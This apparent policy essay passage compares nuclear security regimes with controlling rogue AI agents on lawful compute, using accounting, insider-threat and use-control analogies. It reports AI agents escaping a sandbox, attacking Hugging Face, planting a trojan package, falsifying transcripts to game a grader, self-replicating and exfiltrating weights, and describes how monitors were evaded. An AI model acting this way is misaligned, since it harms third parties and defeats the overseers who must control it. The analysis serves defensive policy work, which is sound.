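The calculation is cruder than it looks. The course's own slides describe the method of combining the two probabilities for a single route as "now-discredited" and keep it only for teaching. Practising analysts instead turn the route into a detailed attack plan, then run simulations or stage mock battles. *Stochastic multi path vulnerability assessment* criticises the assumption that the critical detection point is fixed. When the researchers varied detection and response at random, the point moved and the estimates of interruption spread out. Insiders and the response force had a large influence on the results.

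Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that the alarms fail independently. If the fence sensor in the example went off only when the door sensor did, the pair would catch 80 per cent of intruders rather than 90.

### The same race against an AI agent

Nuclear guidance mostly treats computer security separately from physical protection. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, from July 2025, considers some attacks that combine hacking with a physical break-in but leaves the assessment of computer security to other guides. Gordon and Wyss (2005), at Sandia, assessed two methods for such combined attacks using the same probabilities of detection, interruption and neutralisation. They saw a need for better methods where guards and gates depend on computers. Still, the calculations use only times and probabilities, so they can at least show where a defence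 against an AI agent would fail.

OpenAI's alert in July 2026 came eleven days after its agents had regained internet access and a week after they had gained administrator access at Hugging Face. The agents had already finished their work there, so an alert that late could not have interrupted the attack, however reliable the alarm was.

The response was much quicker than the detection. On 20 July, a day after the alert, OpenAI was blocking the test from running and had temporarily cut off all outgoing network access from its research sandboxes. The company expects its current monitoring to raise an alarm more than a day before such a break-in. If the response again took about a day, that alarm would come only just early enough to prevent the break-in.

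The alert of 27 June came in time, but the staff on call let the test continue. In Bennett's method, assessment is a separate function from detection. This was a failure of assessment, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

An agent that copies itself, which the July agents did not do, is harder to stop in time. The chain that Air and colleagues ran took about 54 minutes per copy. At that pace, an agent could make nearly 300 copies in eleven days, one after another. A real agent would probably run out of easy targets long before that, but an alarm that took even an hour would often come too late to stop the first copy.

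The same experiment shows that one natural source of delay, the work of moving a model's weights after breaking into a server, mostly disappeared within a year. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target server in all 36 of its runs but moved the weights across in only 8. Claude Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of the 37 runs that it did not refuse, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36.

Operators could add their own delay by capping outgoing traffic, much as a thick wall behind an alarm gives guards more time to respond. Sending the 119 gigabytes of the larger Qwen model takes roughly 16 minutes at one gigabit per second but more than 26 hours at 10 megabits per second. But a cap helps only if the agent has no faster route. In some runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, without any suggestion from the researchers, and copied nothing from the machine it was on. A cap on the original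 machine therefore protects very little if the model's weights are public. It also wouldn't stop an agent that stays where it is and sends short commands to other computers.

Defenders of compute can respond faster than nuclear guards, who have to cross a site on foot or by car, because software can disconnect a machine in seconds. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to operate at the speed of the agents. In the worked example, with a response time of under two minutes, all three alarms would come early enough for the defender to respond in time, which would raise the chance of interruption to 0.99. However, false alarms can do more harm than they do at a nuclear site, because an automatic shutdown may ruin days of somebody's legitimate computing, while a guard who runs to an empty corridor loses only a few minutes.

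Independent alarms are also harder to set up. OpenAI lists the independence of its security controls among the lessons of the incident. Some of its agents had falsified entries in their transcripts, and two monitors that read the same falsified transcript are not independent.

### Copies, quantities and recovery

Stealing plutonium reduces the amount at the facility, so the operator can notice the loss. If the police recover all the material, the danger from that theft is over. For this reason, the amended convention requires states to find and recover missing material, and its Article 5 has them notify and help one another.

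None of this works for model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original on the developer's machines. An inventory therefore can't reveal the theft, and recovering one copy does little good if the thief has made others.

Copying also means that responders have to stop every copy of a rogue AI, whereas nuclear guards have neutralised an intruder once they have complete physical control of him. If there were 100 copies and responders had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all.

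The convention's categories have a similar problem. Fifteen grams of plutonium is less dangerous than two kilograms, but a model's weights can't be graded by amount, since a single copy is enough to run the model. Compute can be graded by amount, but the July agents had combined many small allowances, each of which would have fallen into the lowest category. A graded system for AI would have to rely on the other considerations in Principle H, such as attractiveness to an adversary and possible consequences. That would mean grading a model by what it can do and what its machines can reach.

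A footnote to the categories allows used reactor fuel to drop by one category while it gives off more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre, presumably because anyone who tried to carry it off would be badly hurt. The need for rare and expensive hardware protects an AI model a little in a loosely similar way. Air and colleagues doubt that this protection will last, because small models are improving quickly and a capable system could train a smaller one to imitate it.

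### The offences, read against an agent on lawful compute

This table replaces "nuclear material" with "compute" in the convention's list of offences and shows which offences would then describe an agent that misbehaves on its developer's machines or a customer's account. The convention does not apply to computers, and the results are an interpretation of its wording, not an established legal reading.

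| Offence in the amended Article 7 | Fit with an agent on legitimately held compute |
|---|---|
| Theft or robbery | None. The holder still has the machines and gave the agent time on them |
| Embezzlement or fraudulent obtaining | Partial. The agent spends time entrusted to it on something else |
| Moving material across a border without authority | None, unless the weights leave the country |
| Unauthorised use that causes or is likely to cause serious harm | Close |
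| Attacking a facility or interfering with its operation | Close if the agent attacks its host, poor if it attacks others |

The offence of unauthorised use fits well because it doesn't depend on who owns the material or whether anyone has removed it. It requires only an act "without lawful authority" and a serious result. The hard part is deciding what the authority covers. OpenAI had authorised its agents to use the machines but not to attack Hugging Face with them, so the agents had authority if it covers machine time in general, but not if each particular use must be authorised. A law on compute would need to use the narrower meaning, or any agent with a valid account would escape it.

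The convention also sets a high threshold for harm: death, serious injury, or substantial damage to property or the environment. Theft of credentials or private datasets might not qualify, so a version for AI would have to add harm to other people's computer systems.

The amended convention defines sabotage as a deliberate act "directed against a nuclear facility or nuclear material" that could endanger people or the environment through radiation. Some of what OpenAI's agents did to OpenAI resembles this. On 9 July they replaced a trusted piece of software in the company's package store with their own version, which would have run on any machine that requested the original. OpenAI found no machine that had run it.

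The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because OpenAI's machines were working normally while the damage happened at another company. A saboteur usually wants to break the plant, and reactor operators can watch for signs of abnormal behaviour. A rogue AI may need its data centre to keep running properly, so the data centre may show no such signs.

Even so, the rules on sabotage are more useful here than the rules on theft. They focus on possible consequences rather than the inventory of material, and they require the state to limit the damage when prevention fails. For an AI agent, this would mean restricting in advance which systems, passwords and networks it can reach, to limit the damage it could do if it acted without authorisation.

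Like the laws against hacking, however, all the offences require a person who acted intentionally. The articles that follow Article 7 deal with that person's nationality, detention, fair treatment and extradition. Prosecutors could use such rules against someone who knowingly sends an AI agent to do harm, but they would have no offender to extradite if nobody intended the harm.

The convention's duties to protect carry over to AI much better than its criminal half, because they apply before any crime and whether or not there is a criminal. A state could require the holders of large amounts of compute to prepare for an agent that acts on its own, just as Principle E makes a reactor's operator responsible for preparing for thieves.

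But the usual calculation assumes that the adversary starts outside. In the training course, the standard route starts off the site and passes through each layer to the target. An agent on lawful compute starts with a valid account and working passwords, so it is already past the outer layers, where an alarm would have left the most time to respond. In the worked example, an intruder who started just beyond the door sensor would face only the vault sensor, with two minutes of work left. The guards need five minutes, so their chance of interrupting him would fall from 0.90 to zero.

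## Insiders with authorised access, and locks on use

Nuclear security has long had to deal with adversaries who already have authorised access. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thief was an insider or had an insider's help. In the other cases, the material disappeared without anyone noticing, and they think insiders took that too.

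### Access, authority and knowledge

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, revised in 2020, lists three advantages insiders have over outsiders. *Access* is permission to enter places or use systems, including remotely. *Authority* is the power to carry out operations and direct other staff. *Knowledge* is familiarity with the site and its defences. An insider may need only one of these. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant could divert material by issuing a false delivery order.

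Insiders can also choose when to act and spread a theft over time. The guide distinguishes abrupt theft, in which someone takes the whole target at once, from protracted theft, in which someone repeatedly takes amounts too small to show up in the plant's measurements. Over time, a thief could build up a dangerous quantity from lots that are each in a less closely guarded category.

An AI agent working for a company has access, because the company gave it passwords and computing time. It often has knowledge, since it can quickly read the company's code and documents, and it gains authority if the company lets it start other agents or approve changes.

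The IAEA's account of why insiders turn fits less well. The motives it lists are money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion. Bunn and Sagan criticised the 2008 edition for treating every insider threat as malicious, when people with terrible judgement but no wish to hurt anyone have caused serious incidents. The 2020 edition's definition of an insider no longer includes malice but still refers to "an individual". A definition in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*, which concerns the command and control of nuclear weapons, is broader in that it covers people who use their authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

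Bunn and Sagan describe a human case that looks much more like the events of July 2026. Until 2003, the guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, scored "outstanding" in mock attacks, and the scores helped earn $2.2 million in bonuses. Government inspectors later found that managers had told the guards in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said the guards had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag gear, so the system could never score them as shot. The guards cheated to get a good score, as OpenAI's agents did, and not to help terrorists.

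### Vetting, least access and the two-person rule

The IAEA recommends vetting people before they get access. Employers confirm who applicants are, check their documents and assess their trustworthiness, looking for problems such as debts, grievances, addiction or anything a blackmailer could use. They repeat the assessment during employment, more often for people with more access. The IAEA's guide includes network administrators among those people, along with staff who handle nuclear material. Anyone who has not passed the assessment needs an escort in sensitive areas.

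*Least access* means that people can enter only the areas, and use only the computer privileges, that their work requires. *Compartments* divide up places, duties, working hours and information so that one insider is unlikely to have everything needed for theft or sabotage.

Under the *two-person rule*, nobody works alone with the most sensitive material. The two people must be able to see each other and the material, and each must know the work well enough to recognise a wrong step and report it in time. Managers should rotate the pairs where they can, because partners who become friends tend to check each other less carefully.

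Requiring two people to act together can still fail if someone coerces both of them or if they conspire. In 2004 the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers cooperated. According to Bunn and Sagan, thieves kidnapped the managers' families, forced both managers to help and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Conspiracies made up about a tenth of the insider crimes in one database. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

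### The theft at Luch

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole about 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. He had worked there for more than 25 years, and his job was to weigh highly enriched uranium, keep the accounts for it and issue it to research teams. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, date the theft to between May and September and list it as the first significant case of nuclear trafficking from the former Soviet Union.

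Smirnov explained why he stole the uranium in a 1996 Frontline interview, published under the wrong first name as *Yuri Smirnov*. He said inflation had destroyed the value of his salary, and a newspaper article about another uranium theft gave him the idea. He had no buyer, but he hoped to make at most $500, about two years' pay, and wanted a new refrigerator and stove.

The plant allowed for a loss of around 3 per cent of its uranium to spills and residues during processing. Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than the allowance and kept part of the difference, about 1 per cent a month by his own account. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, counts 25 to 30 removals and says Smirnov took 1 per cent of all the plant's material. The two accounts disagree about what the 1 per cent refers to, but either amount would fit within the allowance.

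According to Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia*, the plant's records did not show the loss. Police caught Smirnov by accident on 9 October 1992. He was at the railway station with the uranium, on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer, when he met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. The police arrested the whole group. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

Each lot was roughly 50 to 70 grams, which would put it in Category III, the lowest in the physical protection convention. Together the lots contained nearly 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for Category II but only about one-eighteenth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. Accounts that could reliably detect the diversion of a significant quantity might therefore have missed the whole theft.

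Smirnov would probably have passed vetting, since he was a respected veteran whose circumstances changed after he had earned everyone's trust. Camp, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, thinks a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. Smirnov was allowed to work alone with the uranium, and the exits had no radiation detectors. He also weighed the material and recorded the result himself. The IAEA's guide to accounting for nuclear security recommends giving these jobs to two people who work independently.

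### How material accounting works

A plant's accountants compare the stock that should be there with the stock they can measure. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a laboratory starts the month with 5 kilograms of uranium, receives 40, sends out 41 and finishes with 3.2. The unaccounted-for material is 5 + 40 − 41 − 3.2 = 0.8 kilograms. If the plant tolerates losses of 3 per cent of what it receives, the limit is 1.2 kilograms and nobody investigates. The formula gives the same result whether all 0.8 kilograms is stuck in the pipes or an employee has taken half of it home.

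The recorded and physical inventories should match exactly for items that staff can count, and any difference needs an explanation. Some difference is normal for powders and liquids. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted for* attributes it to measurement uncertainty and the nature of the processing. Operators therefore calculate the combined uncertainty of their measurements to judge whether a difference is unusually large.

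Plants can also calculate the material balance separately for a single room or process, which narrows down where a loss happened. The IAEA notes that these accounting areas are often smaller for nuclear security than for safeguards.

### A ledger for chip-hours

A rogue AI running on lawful compute does not change the number of chips, so a ledger would have to count *chip-hours* (one chip used for one hour).

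Nobody can store an unused chip-hour for later, so the ledger has no opening or closing stock. It compares the hours that the machines could have worked with the hours that somebody can explain. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its ledger might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 | 100% |
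| Logged to known jobs | 6,480,000 | 90% |
| Recorded as idle or out of service | 648,000 | 9% |
| Unexplained | 72,000 | 1% |

A gap of 1 per cent, or 72,000 chip-hours, is enough to run 100 chips all month. Going by the hardware that Air and colleagues describe, those chips could run 100 copies of a mid-sized model or 50 copies of a larger one. An allowance of 3 per cent, like the one at Luch, would hide the use of 300 chips.

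Balancing the ledger more often would raise the alarm sooner but would not make it more sensitive. The same data centre has 240,000 chip-hours in a day, and 1 per cent of that is still equivalent to 100 chips running all day. Smaller accounting areas would help if the missing hours came from one part of the building, but if they were spread evenly, each area would show the same 1 per cent.

Computing time is in some ways easier to account for than uranium. Electronic meters can record time far more precisely than anyone can weigh uranium powder in a pipe, and providers that bill by the hour already keep many of the records. The nuclear rule on separate duties would also apply. One team could collect readings from the machines while another kept the list of approved jobs, with the agents unable to alter either. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts, so a ledger that relied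 on agents' own reports would be of little use.

Such a ledger could expose a rogue deployment that ran on supposedly idle chips or without an approved job. But it would have shown no discrepancy in July 2026, because the hours the agents used belonged to an approved evaluation.

Nuclear inspectors can detect some misuse that leaves the stock unchanged. The IAEA can calculate a research reactor's actual power from the temperature and flow of its coolant, which may reveal that the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared material. Meters on a chip can similarly show that it is busy, but it may be equally busy whether an agent is using it to fix a program or to break into a server.

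The IAEA's accounting guide says that accounting can sometimes also help confirm that staff were authorised to do what they did with the material. For compute, this check matters more than adding up the hours used. Someone would have to compare what a job did with what its approval covered, and the total hours don't show either.

### METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an insider threat assessment for AI agents. It covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public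 information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises evidence on whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and on how hard one would be to stop. As for means, the agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

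The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring about agents' ambitions, but the July incident showed that they can do a lot of damage when they are only trying to pass a test.

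On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied and an adversary could disable or fool it. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that had also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most capable models needed to reason in writing to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find such monitors very hard to defeat.

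METR judged overall that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It thought the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on the company knowing that there is something to look for, and in July OpenAI found out too late. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its findings are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

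The assessment had other limits, most of which METR discloses. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether others did. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR flagged this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says its need for good working relationships affected the design of the process and some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

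A nuclear regulator is in a much stronger position, because a plant cannot withdraw from oversight and keep its licence. Under IAEA guidance, the regulator should inspect facilities periodically and act against operators that fail to account for their material.

### Why a model is hard to vet

Some parts of vetting are easier with a model than with a person. A company can check that a file of weights is an exact copy of the model it approved, which proves identity better than a passport does. It can also test thousands of copies and read their reasoning, without facing the privacy laws that, as the IAEA notes, may restrict inquiries into employees.

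Motives are the hard part to establish. METR gave little weight to *propensity benchmarks*, which score how readily a model misbehaves in tests, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on real incidents, the incentives created by training and the companies' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Employers do much the same when they judge people by their record. Both approaches can fail when circumstances change, as happened with Smirnov, whose record was excellent until prices rose faster than his pay.

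The guards at Y-12 performed well in exercises because they knew that someone was scoring them and knew what to expect. OpenAI's agents likewise reasoned about what their grader would check. A good evaluation score alone doesn't show whether a model is well-behaved or has worked out what the evaluators want to see.

A vetting mistake is much more serious when the insider is a model with many copies. If a plant hires one dishonest engineer, the others are probably still honest. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a dangerous tendency that the tests miss is probably in all of them. This also weakens the two-person rule, because a second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first, and rotating the pairs would not help. Copies do not always behave the same way. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, but hundreds of others cooperated.

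The second "person" should therefore be a human or a quite different model. A human is more clearly independent but cannot watch thousands of agents at once. The IAEA also advises plants to assume that somebody on the response team might be the adversary. An AI company that uses models to read its logs or investigate incidents would need to assume the same of those models.

Deterrence is another weak point. The IAEA expects a non-violent insider to give up if discovery seems likely, and it recommends warning staff that they face punishment for deliberate violations. An AI agent whose run will end within days has no career or freedom to lose. Developers can train a model to avoid bad behaviour they detect, but this may teach it to evade detection.

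Least access is the measure that transfers best to AI, because it does not depend on judging motives. Bunn and Sagan recommend measures against insider theft even where a manager trusts every employee. For computer systems, the IAEA relies less on delay and more on prevention, detection and response, since an insider with high privileges might attack several separate systems remotely at the same time. It suggests monitoring false targets, so that an attempt to open one reveals a possible insider. False targets could also catch an AI agent, whatever its motive.

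Least access also makes agents less useful. Companies give agents broad permissions so that they can work without constant supervision. An agent that had to ask before using each new file or network address would do little harm, but it might also get little work done.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The insider problem is even harder for the military, because soldiers must keep nuclear weapons ready for use without being free to use them. A *permissive action link* is a lock built into a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Higher command releases the code to the crew only with an authorised order. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. Some of those weapons were on allied aircraft with few American guards, and American officials worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use one. Later locks disable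 the weapon after too many wrong codes.

*Two-person control* applies the rule for sensitive material to launching. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one officer to reach both.

Use controls limit what people can do with a weapon they can already reach, whereas guards and fences keep people away from it. An AI agent on lawful compute is in nearly the same position as a weapon's crew, which has lawful custody and has stolen nothing but could use the weapon without authorisation. In this respect, use control is a much better analogue than theft prevention.

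An AI company could apply the same principle by separating an agent's permission to run from its permission to take particular actions. An agent might do ordinary work freely but need approval from someone outside its task to connect to the internet, start many other agents or change the monitoring software. AI chips could also have built-in locks that stop the chips working unless a licence is renewed.

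OpenAI's sandbox was a kind of lock, and the agents got out of it. Engineers can build a permissive action link deep inside a nuclear weapon, so that tampering is likely to ruin the weapon. Most software locks are outside the model, and the model may be very good at finding flaws in software. A stolen warhead is still locked, but a lock outside the model isn't copied with the weights, so stolen weights will run on any suitable machine that lacks the restriction.

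### Where use control fails

A nuclear weapon has one use, which is almost never authorised, so its lock can stay shut and block every attempt made without the code. But compute is in constant use, nearly all of it legitimate, and a meter on the chip cannot distinguish the illegitimate use.

Someone who could see exactly what an agent was doing might still not know whether it had permission. Hacking was the approved task in July, and the attack on Hugging Face used the same skills on a forbidden target. To tell the two apart, a lock would need a list of the systems the agent could lawfully attack. It would also have to check every action against that list, because a single approval at the start would have covered the whole evaluation.

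Frequent checks can make the people doing them careless. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12 and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They had set off several alarms, but Bunn and Sagan report that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. People who had to approve thousands of an AI agent's requests a day would probably start approving them without reading them.

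Use control is most practical for actions that are rare, easy to recognise and dangerous whatever the motive. For example, a company could require two people to approve copying a model's weights out of the data centre. Requiring approval for every password attempt on a server would be less practical, because an agent in an approved security test may make such attempts all day.

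## Resolution 1540: making every state control its own territory

The physical protection convention binds only the countries that have joined it, so thieves and smugglers can look for one that has not. UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) applies to every UN member and aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from nonstate actors. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, traces the resolution to the fear of terrorism after September 2001. Governments also worried about private manufacturers, shippers and brokers who supplied weapons programmes, especially after A.Q. Khan confessed in February 2004 to running such a network.

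### What the resolution requires

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any support to nonstate actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires every state to pass and enforce laws that prohibit nonstate actors from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.

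Paragraph 3 deals with the places where dangerous items lawfully are. Each state must have domestic controls over the weapons and over "related materials", a term that includes equipment and technology. It must:

- account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police its borders and act against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- control exports, transit and re-export, along with the money and transport services behind them, check end users, and penalise violations.

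The resolution's entire duty of physical protection is to have "appropriate effective physical protection measures", whereas the convention's annex specifies categories and quantities in kilograms. The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", and Stimson notes that countries disagree about what is appropriate. It defines related materials as items covered by existing treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists, so a government partly sets the scope of its own duty when it writes its list.

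Even so, the resolution required states to protect nuclear material at domestic sites twelve years before the amended convention did. Its remaining paragraphs set up a committee, preserve existing treaties, invite richer states to help poorer ones, and call for cooperation against trafficking.

### Why it binds states that never agreed to it

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it act against threats to international peace. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, but the Council's decisions bind all UN members because they agreed to carry them out when they accepted the Charter.

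Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that only the first three paragraphs use the words "all States shall" and so create enforceable duties. The others carry political weight. The reporting requirement is therefore weaker than people often assume. Paragraph 4 only "calls upon" members to report on their progress, although Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes them as obliged to do so.

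The Council's five permanent members negotiated among themselves from October 2003 until March 2004, when the draft formally went to the other members. Early versions urged states to interdict suspicious shipments if necessary. According to Datan, China was the last of the five to agree, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed.

Many governments objected that the Security Council's fifteen members were legislating for everybody else. India complained of the Council's "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors. Reaching Critical Will records that Indonesia was still uneasy about this role in a 2007 debate, and that Cuba thought the resolution's ambiguities might allow actions that undermined the UN Charter. Indonesia, Cuba, Iran and South Africa also argued that the drive against proliferation was making people forget disarmament. The Council's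 permanent members all have nuclear weapons, which the resolution requires them only to keep out of other hands.

Defenders replied that the Council was not really legislating, because each state would choose its own measures. This reply is weak, since a state that must pass a law can choose little except the wording. Their stronger argument was that treaty negotiations were too slow for the danger. The drafting was also more open than one would expect from the Council's rules: drafts circulated widely, dozens of states spoke in a public debate before the vote, and the final preamble mentions disarmament, which early drafts did not. But Datan concedes that Resolution 1540 had no recently negotiated treaty to draw on, whereas the counterterrorism duties the Council imposed in 2001 borrowed from one on terrorist financing.

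A year later, on 13 April 2005, the General Assembly adopted the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism by consensus, after seven years of negotiations. The treaty makes it a crime to possess radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill, seriously injure or cause substantial damage, or to use either for that purpose. It also covers attacks on nuclear facilities that release radioactive material or risk doing so. Parties must extradite suspects or submit their cases for prosecution. States consented to this treaty, as they had not to Resolution 1540, but it binds only its parties. It also mostly concerns crimes, while the resolution demands controls over lawful holders as well. Each offence requires a person who acts unlawfully and intentionally, so the treaty is no better suited to a rogue AI than the criminal provisions of the physical protection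 convention.

### The 1540 Committee and its record

All fifteen Council members sit on the committee that oversees the resolution. The Council initially gave the committee a two-year mandate. According to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2663*, the mandates of the committee and the experts who assist it now run until 30 November 2032.

The committee cannot inspect a country or punish it. It collects reports and matches states that want help with those that offer it. It also keeps a table for each country, called a matrix, with a field for each requirement of the resolution. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the fields record the measures a state has taken and are not a judgment on whether it is complying. According to Stimson, the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted, and the committee has never developed a method for deciding which risks a state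 should tackle first.

States have a good record on paperwork. Datan counted 112 national reports by spring 2005. Since then, the number of states that have submitted a first report has reached 185, leaving eight UN members that have never sent one. The 1540 Committee (2025) wrote to those eight again in September 2025. Including later additions, states have submitted 539 reports, and 157 have named an official as a point of contact. Stimson counts 47 that have written a voluntary action plan.

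The evidence on actual controls is less encouraging than the evidence on reporting. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control legislation. The other five may have partial rules, but Resolution 1540 has required export controls since 2004. Stimson describes a 2020 survey that reached the contact points of 105 states and received 34 replies. Many of the officials who replied found reporting difficult or were unsure of their role.

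The committee also works slowly, because any member can block a decision. The Council asked it in 2011 to consider a technical guide for states, and its first such guide, on export controls, came out about fourteen years later. In March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), the committee had no chair, three of its nine expert posts were vacant, and the United States and Russia were arguing over how closely it should supervise the experts. That month, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government told the Council that agreement on the committee's yearly programme could not be taken for granted. A full review of how states are carrying out the resolution is due by December 2027.

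Poorer countries have complained about the burden from the start. In the 2007 debate, El Salvador, Indonesia, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa argued that reporting is hard for small states, and New Zealand made a similar point for the Pacific islands. The usual response is to offer assistance, which paragraph 7 invites. UNODA describes a February 2026 course in India for over 20 officials from nine Asian and African countries, and an April workshop in Costa Rica for more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions.

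That help is useful, but it also gives an idea of how much work compliance takes. Costa Rica has no nuclear industry and was still writing its plan 22 years after the resolution. Stimson thinks it is promising to offer assistance that also brings clear development benefits. For example, customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part may also be better at catching ordinary smuggling.

### The usual writing on AI and Resolution 1540

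Most work connecting AI with the resolution is about people using AI to obtain or deliver weapons. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous system specially designed to deliver such weapons already counts as a means of delivery. She wants the Council to widen the resolution to cover AI's effect on weapons development. She also thinks the resolution leaves out dual-use technology, but this is hard to reconcile with its text, which defines related materials to include listed items that "could be used" to make weapons.

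Officials who license exports weigh the item, its destination, its stated use and its end user. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the first three become less informative with AI. The same technique may be useful in a factory or a weapons plant, a buyer can retrain a civilian model for military work, and cloud services let someone use advanced chips without importing any. Officials would therefore rely more on who the end user is. Kim worries that governments would then treat rival states as the threat, although the resolution was meant for nonstate actors.

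Diplomats have the same concern about human users. UNODA reports that a forum in Manila in March 2026 discussed AI and semiconductors as problems for export control. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) predicted that briefers at a Council meeting that September would focus on militants' use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms.

These are serious problems, but solving them would do little about an agent that acts on its own. Kim's remaining test, the identity of the end user, fails when the user is a respectable company that has lost control of its software. A rogue AI might also do great harm without involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and the resolution would then not apply.

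### Could an AI agent be a nonstate actor?

The resolution defines a nonstate actor as an "individual or entity" that lacks any state's lawful authority for the activity concerned.

An AI agent is not an individual, and no country is known to treat one as a legal entity. But the resolution's definition of a non-state actor does not require an entity to be a legal one, and the preamble's examples include groups on the UN's terrorism list, such as al-Qaida, which was not registered anywhere. Someone could therefore argue that "entity" covers a program. The governments that drafted the text were thinking of people and their organisations, though, and the broader reading would achieve little. Paragraph 2 requires states to prohibit certain acts by law. A court can fine a company or imprison its managers, but it cannot try a program or deter one with the threat of a sentence.

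The part about authority is more useful. Authority is tied to a specific activity, so the same person can act for the state in one task and as a nonstate actor in another. A technician at a government reactor has lawful authority to handle uranium but not to sell it. A law on compute would likewise have to tie an agent's authority to each activity separately.

It can still be difficult to judge whether an actor had authority for a particular activity when nobody has set clear limits. Datan doubted that the definition would have covered Khan, because his network was so closely tied to the Pakistani state, which had deliberately blurred the lines of authority. A company that gives an AI agent broad permissions and vague instructions creates similar uncertainty, usually unintentionally.

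The agent therefore cannot take the place of the nonstate actor in paragraph 2. The remaining duties fall on states and, through national law, on the people and companies that hold compute.

### What a similar duty for compute would require

The Council has adopted nothing like this for compute. The table is a sketch of how each binding paragraph might translate.

| Resolution 1540 | A version for compute | Main difficulty |
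|---|---|---|
| 1. No state support | Governments do not knowingly give machines, money or weights to a rogue AI | A government may not know what its own machines are running |
| 2. Criminal laws | Offences for people who knowingly help a rogue AI or keep it running | Perhaps nobody helped it |
| 3(a). Accounting | Holders record each job, who approved it and what the approval covers | An agent can exceed its approval without exceeding its hours |
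| 3(b). Physical protection | Least access, monitoring that agents cannot alter, and a tested way to shut them down | Tight limits make agents less useful |
| 3(c). Borders and policing | An authority that can order machines stopped, including at another country's request | An agent may copy itself abroad in under an hour |
| 3(d). Exports and end users | Checks on customers who rent compute | A respectable customer passes |

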